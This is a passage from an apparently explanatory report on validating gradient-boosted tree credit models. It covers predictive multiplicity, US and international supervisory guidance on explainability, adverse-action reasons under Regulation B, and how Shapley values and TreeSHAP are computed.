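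If earlier trees have given these customers the same 20% PD as customers with three missed payments, the model predicts 8 defaults among them, but only 5 occurred. With the formula and settings from the first section, the next tree can give them a leaf number of −0.41, which shrinkage reduces to −0.12. Their PD falls to 18%, so the bank treats a customer who misses a fourth payment as safer than it did after the third. Later trees can push the PD further towards 12.5%.

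A scorecard developer would probably combine three and four missed payments into one band, or at least notice the odd weight. Developers of boosted trees can require a minimum number of borrowers in each leaf. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) set the minimum at 100 to limit overfitting on rare patterns. This reduces the noise in the leaves' observed default rates but does not remove it. If the true default rate is 25%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points in a leaf of 40 borrowers and still 4.3 points in a leaf of 100.

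Developers can also use monotone constraints, covered in a later section, to prevent reversals in chosen variables. But some reversals are real, and Koklev left variables unconstrained when the evidence on their direction was mixed. The validator therefore has to find each reversal and determine whether it reflects a real pattern among borrowers or chance in the sample.

### Flat predictions outside the training range

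A tree can only sort borrowers by the cut-offs it learned from past data. Suppose nobody in the training data spent more than 60% of their income on debt payments, and the highest cut-off for that share in any tree is 55%. An applicant who spends 58% and one who spends 95% are then on the same side of every debt-payment cut-off, so if they are otherwise alike, the model gives them the same PD.

A logistic regression that uses the percentage directly, with a weight of +0.03 per point, would raise the second applicant's PD to 33%. That number is also a guess, since the bank has no experience with such borrowers. But it errs in a more sensible direction, and a reader of the model can see the assumption behind it.

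A scorecard with bands is also flat at the ends. The band "over 80% of limits in use" gives the same points to borrowers at 81% and 100%. But the top band is printed in the table, where the validator can see it and the lender can decide to send extreme cases to an underwriter. In a boosted model, the cut-offs for each variable are spread over hundreds of trees, and someone has to extract the last one.

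The problem is worse when the whole economy leaves the training range. If a model includes the unemployment rate and was trained on years when the rate stayed between 4% and 8%, its PDs will be the same at 9% as at 14%. A bank that used the model to estimate provisions for a severe recession would get a figure that did not increase as unemployment rose above 8%.

### Settings chosen by search

A developer has to choose the learning rate (the fraction used for shrinkage), the number of trees, the number of leaves, the minimum size of a leaf, the share of variables and of borrowers that each tree can use, and the strength of one or two penalties. Five candidate values for each of eight settings give 390,625 combinations. Software tries some of them and keeps the one that scores best on a validation sample of past loans set aside for this purpose.

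Validators normally ask for a reason behind each important choice, but a developer's only reason for using 63 leaves per tree may be that 63 scored better than 31. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), a banking overview, notes that the best number of trees varies with the learning rate and the complexity of each tree, so a developer also cannot justify each setting separately.

The search also overstates the performance of the combination it selects. Suppose 200 combinations all have a true AUC of 0.780, and chance makes their scores on the validation sample vary with a standard deviation of 0.002. The best of the 200 will then score about 0.785, but its AUC on new loans will still be about 0.780. Developers can avoid this by reporting the AUC on loans that played no part in the search, and validators should ask whether they did.

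### Variables that can replace one another

Credit files contain many variables that measure nearly the same thing, such as the share of card limits in use and the card balance relative to income. If a scorecard includes both, the logistic regression may give one a weight of +1.6 and the other −0.7, and the validator will notice that the second has the wrong sign.

Boosted trees rarely produce such a visible symptom. At each split the software picks the variable with the largest gain, even if the lead is slight, so a small change in the data can reverse the choice. One trained model might add 0.8 to the log-odds for heavy card use and 0.1 for a high balance relative to income, while another adds 0.2 and 0.7. For a borrower who is high on both measures, each model adds 0.9 in total, so from starting log-odds of −3.0 they give the same PD of 10.9%.

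Most borrowers who are high on one variable are high on the other, so the two models will have nearly the same AUC. But for someone with a good income who has used most of the tiny limit on their only card, and so owes very little, the first model gives a PD of 10.0% and the second gives 5.7%. A bank that declines applicants above 8% would reject this person with the first model and approve them with the second.

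It is also unclear which of the two a validator should interpret. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) traces this difficulty to the statistician Leo Breiman, who named it the Rashomon effect in 2001. Averaging the good models into one may not solve the problem, because there can be many good averages too. Explanations computed from such models can also be unstable. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examined this with 100 XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

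### Equal scores, different decisions

Models with about the same overall performance can give different answers for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* that a model with 90% accuracy and one with 91% accuracy can disagree on as few as 1% of cases, or on as many as 19% if they make entirely different mistakes.

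Suppose a bank trains its model five times with different random seeds, and every version has an AUC of 0.78. One applicant gets PDs of 6.9%, 7.4%, 7.8%, 8.5% and 9.1%. With a cut-off at 8%, three versions approve and two decline. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) measures this disagreement with a conflict ratio, the share of models in the minority. Here it is 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. An applicant with a PD of about 2% in all five versions has a conflict ratio of zero.

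Boosting creates many opportunities for such disagreement because it chooses its trees in sequence. In *RashomonGB*, a 2024 conference paper, Hsu, Brugere and colleagues at JPMorganChase trained several nearly equivalent trees in each round. Choosing between two trees in each of ten rounds gives 1,024 different models. The researchers also derived a mathematical result suggesting that the set of near-equal models grows with the number of rounds. Adding trees to gain a little accuracy can therefore make individual decisions more arbitrary.

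*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026), by the same author as the decision-tree study, reports the most detailed recent measurements on credit data. Cavus used nine public datasets with between 1,000 and about 250,000 records. For each dataset, software trained up to 20 models, including XGBoost and other boosted trees, random forests (averages of many separate trees), neural networks and logistic regressions. Cavus kept every model whose AUC was within 5% of the best one and counted how often the others reached a different decision from the best model on unseen data.

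On average, 6.2% of the other models disagreed with the best model about a person in the larger class, which in credit data is normally the people who repaid. For the smaller class, normally the defaulters, the figure was 13.8%. The models hardly ever disagreed where their average confidence was above 90%, but close to the cut-off, 50% to 80% of them disagreed with the best model.

These figures probably overstate the problem a validator would face with one boosted-tree model. A tolerance of 5% is generous. On the Taiwanese card data, where the best AUC was 0.777, a model with an AUC of 0.738 would have counted as equally good. The comparison also mixes very different types of model, and one of the nine datasets concerns bank marketing. On the other hand, Cavus used a PD cut-off of 50%, and few lenders would set theirs that high. Many more applicants have PDs near 8% than near 50%, so with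 a cut-off near 8%, a small change in PD could alter more decisions.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied a stricter standard to neural networks. Models with an AUC of about 0.89 made conflicting predictions on 5.3% of the cases in a credit dataset. Training on 5% more data changed 2.9% of the decisions, and the original models had already disagreed on 85% of those cases. A bank could use such a test to predict which decisions will change after the next routine update.

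Cavus also tested rescaling the PDs after training, as Tiwari did. With the most common method, the disagreement rate for the smaller class fell from 13.8% to 8.4%. But on two small datasets with 1,000 and 1,319 records, where the PDs were already accurate, rescaling made the PDs less accurate and increased the disagreement. Each had only 200 to 264 records for fitting the adjustment, too few to separate a real pattern from noise.

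Fixing the random seed makes training repeatable, which helps an auditor reproduce the model, but it doesn't show that the chosen seed was better than another. Retraining with new seeds alone is too weak a test. In an experiment with artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues found that 10,000 decision trees trained on the same sample missed much of the true conflict, while 200 trees trained on random resamples of the data found most of it.

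Other researchers consider the problem manageable. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of reoffending, concludes that the number of good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that the effect may be much milder than worst-case calculations suggest. Hsu and colleagues also note that few cases are affected. They reduced disagreement by averaging several trees in each round, with about the same accuracy, but this made the model 20 times as complex, which they acknowledge could make it harder to audit. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a method for adjusting near-equal models until they agree, without losing accuracy.

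For a bank's total provisions, most of these differences cancel out, but they matter to applicants near the cut-off. They also matter to the validator, because when two models with the same AUC rely on different variables, the AUC cannot show which is more conceptually sound. Beating the alternatives by 0.001 is therefore almost no evidence of a model's conceptual soundness. When AUCs are this close, the bank can often choose a more sensible model with little or no loss of accuracy.

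### Is a boosted tree really a black box?

A model builder could reasonably object that nothing in a boosted tree is hidden. The file contains every question, cut-off and leaf number, and the same applicant always gets the same PD. Because the model is only a sum, researchers can even verify its behaviour formally, as in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019). A validator can also test the model directly, and can find the reversal after the fourth missed payment just by scoring a million customers with three missed payments, changing the three to a four, scoring them again and counting how many PDs fall.

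Scorecards are also less transparent than their reputation suggests. A lender with seven scorecards, each with 15 characteristics in five bands, has 525 weights. *Comment*, a 2006 reply to the statistician David Hand, concedes that building a scorecard involves many decisions with no obviously correct answer.

A validator can get an exact answer to any precise question about a boosted tree's behaviour, so calling the model a black box is misleading if it suggests that nobody can find out what it does. The difficulty is knowing which questions to ask. Every lender expects risk to rise with missed payments, so that test is obvious, but hardly anyone would think to test whether the model treats new customers differently if they owe between $1,150 and $1,250.

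A validator can still judge each of the 525 weights separately, because each has the same effect on the odds of everyone its scorecard covers. The only interactions are those someone created by dividing customers into seven groups. A validator can't judge a leaf in a boosted tree this way, because it has no independent meaning.

A finished boosted-tree model is deterministic, but the validator also has to judge the process that produced it, which may involve chance. A standard logistic regression has one best set of weights for a given set of data and variables, so refitting it changes nothing. In tests on simulated health data, *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found that predictions for individuals were stable when the fitting procedure was deterministic and unstable when it involved chance. Two runs of a boosted tree on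 the same data should match if the procedure doesn't randomly sample variables or borrowers, but many developers use sampling to reduce overfitting.

The 2006 reply to Hand also explains that credit scorers prefer to work where a small change in their modelling decisions changes the model only a little, and would be wary of a technique that gave markedly different results unless similar models surrounded it. A validator can apply this standard to a boosted tree by changing the seed, the sample and a few settings and comparing the PDs. A model whose PDs change little is more trustworthy, although the test cannot show whether the stable patterns make sense.

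The scorecard's main advantage is that its developer had to propose, or at least accept, each characteristic and band, so a validator can challenge the reasons for them. The scorecard also assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale, which the validator can test. A boosted tree assumes very little about how risk depends on the inputs, and its developer may never have seen most of the patterns it uses. As *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) puts it, algorithmic models "come with few inherent guarantees", so their users need additional procedures to check that the models rely on the right information. In their 2026 guidance, the US agencies suggest measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models where it is impractical to evaluate a model's theory.

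## Why the guidance leads to a demand for explanations

Neither the 2011 guidance nor the 2026 guidance contains a rule that a bank must be able to explain its models. Yet explainability is the AI issue that financial firms raise most with their supervisors, according to a survey by the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a trade association, and the consultancy EY. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) of the Bank for International Settlements, reports this result.

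Bankers and supervisors infer the demand from what the guidance does contain. Laid out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A bank must judge a material model fit for its purpose before relying on it.
2. Test scores alone cannot settle whether the model is fit.
3. The rest of the evidence must come from understanding how the model turns inputs into scores.
4. Nobody can read a boosted tree directly.
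5. Post-hoc explanations supply the missing understanding.

A bank that accepts all five claims and wants to approve card applicants with a boosted tree must produce explanations of the model. Without the claim about post-hoc explanations, the argument would imply that the bank should not rely on the model at all. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates takes this position on models from outside suppliers, which a bank must not consider fit for purpose unless it fully understands them. The US agencies were more lenient in 2011. They accepted that a bank might have to rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs slightly and seeing how the output changes.

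### Objections to the premises

Banks have a fairly firm duty in practice to judge a model before relying on it, even though the 2026 guidance is not binding and allows for urgent exceptions. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reported for Reuters on the OCC's November framework and noted that banks typically comply closely with such nonbinding guidance. Banks also have their own money at stake. Whether a bank keeps to the duty when a profitable model is waiting depends on its approval rules, which are covered in the section on documentation, conditions of use and sign-off.

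Google, which sells AI services to banks, disputes the claim that test scores are not enough. In a paper on the earlier guidance, it argued that "extensive and ongoing testing focused on outcomes" should be the primary way to satisfy regulators. The objection is serious because the bank wants to know who will default, and a record of accurate predictions through good years and bad is stronger evidence than any explanation. But the bank has to decide whether to use a model before it has that record. The model that relied on a flag set by the bank's own reviewers would have passed its tests on past data and failed as soon as the reviewers stopped setting the flag. The section on outcome tests, challenger models and justified complexity examines how far better testing can solve this problem.

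Even if testing leaves a gap, the bank may be able to fill it without understanding how inputs become scores. The model with the flag had one input and two possible PDs, so anyone could understand it completely. The problem was where the flag came from, which the bank could find in its records but not in the model. A bank can also compare a boosted tree with a model it already trusts and investigate the cases where they disagree. The best reply to this argument is that understanding a model helps a validator decide what to investigate, since someone who knows that it relies heavily on a staff flag will ask about the flag. The section on outcome tests and challenger models covers comparisons between models, and the section on documentation covers the origin of the data.

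Nobody can read the boosted-tree models that banks usually build, but developers can build ones that are readable. If each tree uses only one variable, the whole model reduces to one curve per variable, which a validator can inspect much like a scorecard. The section on boosted trees constrained so that they can be read directly discusses the drawbacks of such limits.

The most doubtful claim is that post-hoc explanations supply the missing understanding. A post-hoc method computes a description of the model, which misleads the validator if it is inaccurate. Even with an accurate description, the validator must still work out whether the model's behaviour makes sense. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes work by three researchers in Germany who concluded that the most popular methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong. Two sections examine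 whether explanations supply that understanding, one on what Shapley values compute and leave out, and one on whether an explanation can serve as validation evidence.

It is hard to deny that a bank should judge a card-approval model before using it, and that a good AUC is not enough. The disagreement is mainly about what else the bank needs, and the US agencies changed their wording on this question in 2026.

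### From "thorough understanding" to "interpretability measures"

The OCC gave its fullest account of explainability in an August 2021 handbook booklet that it has since rescinded. It acknowledged that conceptual soundness can be difficult to evaluate for models that use AI, because their theory and logic may not be transparent. The appropriate level of explanation depended on how the bank used the model and on the risk of that use. For significant decisions such as credit underwriting, the OCC wanted banks to have a "thorough understanding of how the model arrived at its conclusions".

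The booklet also told examiners to discuss with managers how the bank checked whether its staff understood the way its models worked and made decisions, what limitations it had identified, and what other controls it used to compensate. Under this standard, a bank could have used a boosted tree with little explanation to choose who received a marketing leaflet, but for card approvals it needed staff who could explain why the model gave one kind of customer a PD of 20% and another 6%.

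The Federal Reserve and the other agencies cover the subject in one sentence of the 2026 guidance. They write that examining the theory behind some models may matter, but that for others a bank may find it more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". The new wording changes several things for a bank that uses a boosted tree.

The most important change is the word "or". Suppose a bank's boosted tree has an AUC of 0.78, its old scorecard has 0.76, and the two models give nearly the same PD to most customers. The bank could offer this comparison as its evidence of conceptual soundness without computing any explanations. In 2021 an OCC examiner could have pointed out that nobody at the bank understood the cases where the models differed. An examiner today has no comparable text to cite. The agencies no longer claim that the remaining evidence must come from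 understanding the model, and now treat understanding as one option.

The assessment has also shifted from people's understanding to interpretability measures. In 2021, the OCC asked whether people at the bank understood the model. Software computes interpretability measures, and a bank can file a chart of the most important variables without anyone learning much from it. A conscientious validator would study the chart, but the sentence does not mention that step.

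The reason for choosing a method has also changed. In 2021, the amount of explanation depended on how much was at stake, but in 2026 the choice between methods depends on which is more practical. The stakes still affect how rigorous validation should be, but no text now links high stakes to explanation in particular.

Other parts of the 2026 guidance retain some of the older expectation. The agencies state that effective use of a model depends on a clear understanding of its limitations. They also consider it sound practice for a bank that buys a model to understand its conceptual soundness, design and development data. It would be strange to expect less of a bank that built its own model, so a validator can reasonably cite this passage to support a request for explanations.

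### Explainability and interpretability

The 2026 guidance does not define "interpretability", and the word has no settled meaning. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use it to mean the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings. They use "explainability" to mean the extent to which someone can explain the model's output to a person, for instance by saying why the model recommended accepting an application. An interpretable model is always explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable.

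A scorecard is both interpretable and explainable, because the weights that produce the score also explain it. An ordinary boosted tree is at best explainable. Its developers can report that heavy card use was the main reason for a high PD, but they cannot show the full calculation in a form a person could follow. With 500 trees of depth 6, a single PD can depend on as many as 3,000 yes-or-no answers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once. A scorecard with 15 characteristics also exceeds that number, but a reader can consider them one at a time.

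Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may be told "yes, to a certain extent". Other organisations use the words differently. In 2021 the US agencies defined explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to the FSI paper's interpretability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology links explainability with how a system reached a decision and interpretability with why, the reverse of the FSI paper's usage. A bank could therefore take "interpretability measures" as a request for post-hoc attributions such as SHAP, or for evidence that people can read the model itself. The first meaning is more likely, because a model that people can read rarely needs a separate measure.

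### A mostly implicit duty, and an irony

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, including the 2011 guidance and the OCC booklet. They found that only a couple explicitly mentioned explainability. In the rest, the duty to explain models was implicit in other provisions. For example, a board cannot oversee models it does not understand, and a developer cannot document a model's logic and limitations without knowing them. Staff who use a model also need some idea of how it works to question results that look wrong. The Canadian draft they reviewed came closest to an explicit rule, since it called on validators to ensure that the people concerned could understand the model.

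Supervisors want stricter checks on riskier models, and they count complexity as part of a model's risk. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority lists a lack of explainability among the causes of complexity. The guidance therefore makes explanations most important for models that are hard to explain.

Suppose a bank can approve applicants for its $10 billion card portfolio with either a scorecard or a boosted tree. The two models are equally material, but the boosted tree has higher inherent risk, so the bank's policy puts it in a stricter tier. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) recommends covering every aspect of validation in greater detail for a higher-risk model, while validation of a lower-risk model may consist mainly of basic outcomes analysis and periodic monitoring. The validator therefore asks for more explanation of the boosted tree, even though it is harder to explain.

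The result is ironic but reasonable, since a validator has more reason to probe a model that nobody can interpret. But the extra scrutiny gives the developer a reason to play down the model's complexity when the bank assigns it to a tier. The FSI paper also considers letting banks use some complex models that fall short on explainability but clearly perform better, which bears on the question of when complexity is justified.

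FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, said in 2024 that the results of some AI models cannot be understood, explained or reproduced, so nobody can assess them critically. It examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. Its questions included what drove the application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions.

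The two Dutch supervisors, De Nederlandsche Bank and the Authority for the Financial Markets, pointed out that the international rules for the IRB approach require capital models to produce "plausible and intuitive" results, but an AI model's estimate can be counterintuitive and still more accurate than a traditional model's. A validator could therefore reject a true pattern because it looked odd, or accept a chance pattern because it might be true. The fall in predicted risk after a fourth missed payment was a chance pattern, but the validator could not know that from its shape alone.

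In 2001, before banks had boosted trees, Basel's rule-makers wrote that "a 'black box' that is not well understood by bank personnel" gives no confidence in a bank's PD estimates. Banks have since used machine learning in this area anyway. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which has used it to calculate capital for credit risk. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) suggested in an earlier FSI paper, *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, that supervisors tell banks what explanations they expect and what to look for when choosing a method. The US agencies have not done so for boosted trees.

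### What the validator, the examiner and the borrower need

Much of the confusion about explanations comes from treating three different requests as one.

| Who asks | What they want to know | What would answer them |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | How the model behaves across all kinds of borrowers | Tests of how the PD changes with each important variable, and for whom it changes differently |
| Examiner | Whether the bank understands and controls its model | Validation reports, the problems staff found, and what the bank changed as a result |
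| Refused borrower | Why the bank turned down this application | The main factors that counted against it |

Researchers call the validator's kind of explanation global and the borrower's kind local. A local explanation covers one output, such as a PD of 9% for one applicant, and identifies the inputs that drove it. A global explanation describes general patterns. A bank can have thousands of accurate local explanations and still lack a global one if nobody has combined them.

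Examiners mostly want evidence about the bank. An examiner who sees a chart of SHAP values will want to know who looked at it, what they questioned and whether anything changed. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published such questions for AI, along with documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Morrison Foerster note that the OCC's November framework includes explainability among several factors that a bank might use to classify the risk of an AI system. The OCC intends that framework mainly for generative and agentic systems.

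Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, recently treated two of these requests as one. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group's AI director, Evan LeFlore, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it could not explain why an AI model had refused someone credit. He has a point, since a bank that cannot explain a decision probably does not understand its model well, but the model may still be bad even if the bank can explain every decision.

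### Reasons for a refused borrower

The borrower's claim to an explanation has the firmest legal basis of the three. It comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A US lender that takes "adverse action", such as refusing an application, must notify the applicant and either state the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. The duty can also arise after the loan is open. Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*, a consumer guide, lists lowering an existing credit limit and closing an account as common examples of adverse action.

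Under Regulation B, a lender must name factors it actually considered, not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

A scorecard makes it easy to find the reasons. One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant with people who narrowly passed and name the factors on which the applicant did worst relative to them. If the lender's cut-off is 5%, the applicant from the first section, whose scorecard PD was 6.3%, would be declined.

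| Characteristic | Applicant's weight | Average weight of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Missed payments | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Length of credit history | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

People who just passed have average log-odds of −3.0, and the applicant has −2.7. The differences add up to this gap of 0.3. The lender's principal reasons are the high use of card limits and, to a lesser extent, the share of income that goes to debt.

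A boosted tree has no weights to put in such a table, so the lender needs a post-hoc method that assigns part of the score to each variable. This is a large part of why attributions are so common in lending. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the most widely used explanation methods were SHAP and feature importance, which ranks variables by how much the model relies on them.

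The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, once explained how the rule applies to such models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific and accurate reasons, and could not defend themselves by claiming not to understand their own methods. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on Regulation B's sample form when it was not the real one.

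The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and does not appear to have reinstated either by December 2026. In its notice, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime, as the trade body America's Credit Unions reports in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) published advice on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

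The withdrawal removed the CFPB's interpretation but left the regulation itself in place, so a lender that refuses someone credit because of a boosted tree's score must still give that person specific reasons. The agency amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July, but the changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes, not the requirement to give reasons. Two organisations sued over these changes on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

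From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct errors, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions such as credit assessments. In a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. SmarterArticles points out that handing over the algorithm is not enough.

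### An accurate letter from a faulty model

The recent graduate applied to transfer a balance of $1,200. The boosted tree gave her a PD of about 20% because of the defaults from the old phone promotion, compared with about 6% for other new customers. The bank's cut-off is 8%, so it refused her.

The letter gives two principal reasons: a short credit history and the amount of credit requested. Both are specific and true of the model, which would have given her a much lower PD if either had been different. The bank has met its duty under Regulation B. But the model is wrong about her, because she had nothing to do with the phone promotion and the promotion has ended.

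The letter does not reveal the fault because "amount of credit requested" sounds sensible, and any reader will assume that she asked for too much. In fact, the bank would have approved a larger request of $1,300. If the letter had included this fact, she would probably have phoned the bank to ask why. Such a statement is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Regulation B does not require one, though Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it may suit ordinary consumers better than a technical account.

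Reading more letters would not help much. If one refusal in 200 comes from this group, a random sample of 50 letters has a 78% chance of containing none of them, and a reader who did find one would see nothing wrong with it. A validator can find the problem by scoring new customers repeatedly while raising the balance in steps from $1,000 to $1,400. The PD would jump from 6% to 20% and back. This test checks how the model behaves over a whole range of applicants, and the bank does not need to run it to write a lawful letter.

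A letter can also accurately name a variable that the lender should not be using. The Federal Reserve has warned that records of rent and employment can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A lender could truthfully give "rental history" as its reason and still have a fair lending problem.

Conversely, a bank might have a sound model with accurate PDs but a separate program that chooses the reasons badly, for example by always picking the closest phrase from a standard list. Refused applicants would get misleading letters and the bank would breach Regulation B, even though its credit losses would be no higher than the model predicted.

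## Shapley values: what they compute and what they leave out

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the input variables. It uses a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members.

### One applicant and two facts

Suppose a small boosted-tree model uses only two facts, whether an applicant's card use is high and whether they have ever paid late. It gives these log-odds of default, with the PD in brackets:

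| | No late payment | Past late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low card use | −4.0 (1.8%) | −2.5 (7.6%) |
| High card use | −3.0 (4.7%) | 0 (50%) |

High card use alone adds 1.0 to the log-odds, and a late payment alone adds 1.5. Together they add 4.0, so the two facts interact.

If all four combinations are equally common, the average log-odds is −2.375. An applicant with both risk factors has log-odds of 0, which is 2.375 above average. One way to divide this gap is to reveal the two facts one at a time and track the average prediction. Applicants with high card use average −1.5, so revealing card use first raises the prediction by 0.875, and revealing the late payment then raises it by the remaining 1.5. In the other order, the late payment raises the prediction by 1.125, to −1.25, and card use raises it by the remaining 1.25.

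| Order | Credit to card use | Credit to late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Late payment first | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| Average | 1.0625 | 1.3125 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values, and they add up to 2.375. For a model with a set $N$ of $M$ variables, the value for variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

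Here $S$ is a set of variables already revealed, $|S|$ is the number of variables in it, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only those variables are known. The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when variable $i$ is also revealed. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of revealing the variables in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With two variables, each order counts for half.

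In a scorecard the features don't interact, so each gets the same credit whatever order they are added in. A feature's Shapley value is the applicant's weight for it minus the average weight in the comparison group. The previous section's table of reasons for refusing a borrower was therefore a set of Shapley values, with people who had only just passed as the comparison group.

### The properties that single out the rule

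Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, list three properties that a way of dividing up a prediction should have:

- Local accuracy: the credits add up exactly to the gap between the prediction and the average.
- Missingness: a variable that has no effect on $v$ gets no credit.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a variable contributes more, or the same, whatever else is known, its credit does not fall.

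Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of credits, only the Shapley value has all three.

Simpler methods for trees tend to lack consistency. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate this with a model of disease risk that predicts 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The average is 20, so each symptom gets a Shapley value of 30. An older method credits each symptom with the change in prediction at its split along the patient's path through the tree. If the tree splits on fever first, fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. The researchers then add 10 to the prediction for anyone with a cough, and the new tree splits on cough first. Cough now matters more, but its credit under the older method falls from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

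The importance charts built into tree software have the same flaw. One measure, gain, adds up how much a variable's splits improved the fit, and another counts the splits. In the altered model, both rank fever above cough. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) add in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* that such measures do not show whether a higher value of the variable makes a borrower look riskier or safer.

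The uniqueness result applies only after someone has defined $v(S)$, the prediction when some variables are unknown, and a boosted tree does not come with a definition. XGBoost will score an applicant whose income field is blank, but that score reflects how past borrowers with blank fields behaved, not an average over possible incomes. Someone has to choose how to fill in the unknown variables, and different choices give different Shapley values for the same applicant.

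### How TreeSHAP computes the values

The formula needs $v(S)$ for every subset of the variables, and 18 variables have 262,144 subsets. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, computes exact Shapley values without evaluating each subset separately.

A variable's Shapley value for a sum of trees is the sum of its values for the individual trees, so TreeSHAP can handle each tree separately. When a split uses a known variable, TreeSHAP sends the applicant down the branch that matches their value. When the variable is unknown, it sends the applicant down both branches and weights each by the share of training borrowers who took it. In the first tree of the boosting example, 200 of 1,000 borrowers used more than 80% of their limits and got +0.40, while the others got −0.11. With card use unknown, the tree's expected output is 0.2 × 0.40 − 0.8 × 0.11, or about −0.01. Card use therefore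 gets a credit of 0.41 from this tree for an applicant who uses more than 80% of their limit.

For larger trees, the algorithm walks down from the top and tracks the share of subsets that would reach each branch. It keeps a separate tally for each subset size, because the formula weights subsets by size. At each leaf, it uses the tallies to credit the variables on the path. A path in a tree of depth 6 involves at most six variables, however many the model has.

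For a model with $T$ trees, $L$ leaves per tree, $M$ variables and depth $D$, Tree SHAP reduces the computation of Shapley values from the order of $TL2^M$ steps to $TLD^2$. With 500 trees of depth 6 and 18 variables, the number of steps falls from about 8.4 billion to 1.2 million. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 variables in 0.08 seconds. A bank can therefore compute attributions for its entire portfolio, not just a sample of refused applicants.

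In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) replaced the TreeSHAP code in XGBoost with a version that ran 1.06 to 10.6 times faster on ordinary processors in their tests. The new version computes the same quantity, so a validator who recalculates old attributions with it should see only rounding differences.

### When two facts always occur together

The definition of $v(S)$ matters most when variables are correlated, as credit variables often are. Suppose high card use and late payments always occur together, so there are only two types of applicant, in equal numbers. Applicants with neither risk factor have log-odds of −4, and those with both have log-odds of 0. The average is −2, so an applicant with both factors is 2 above it.

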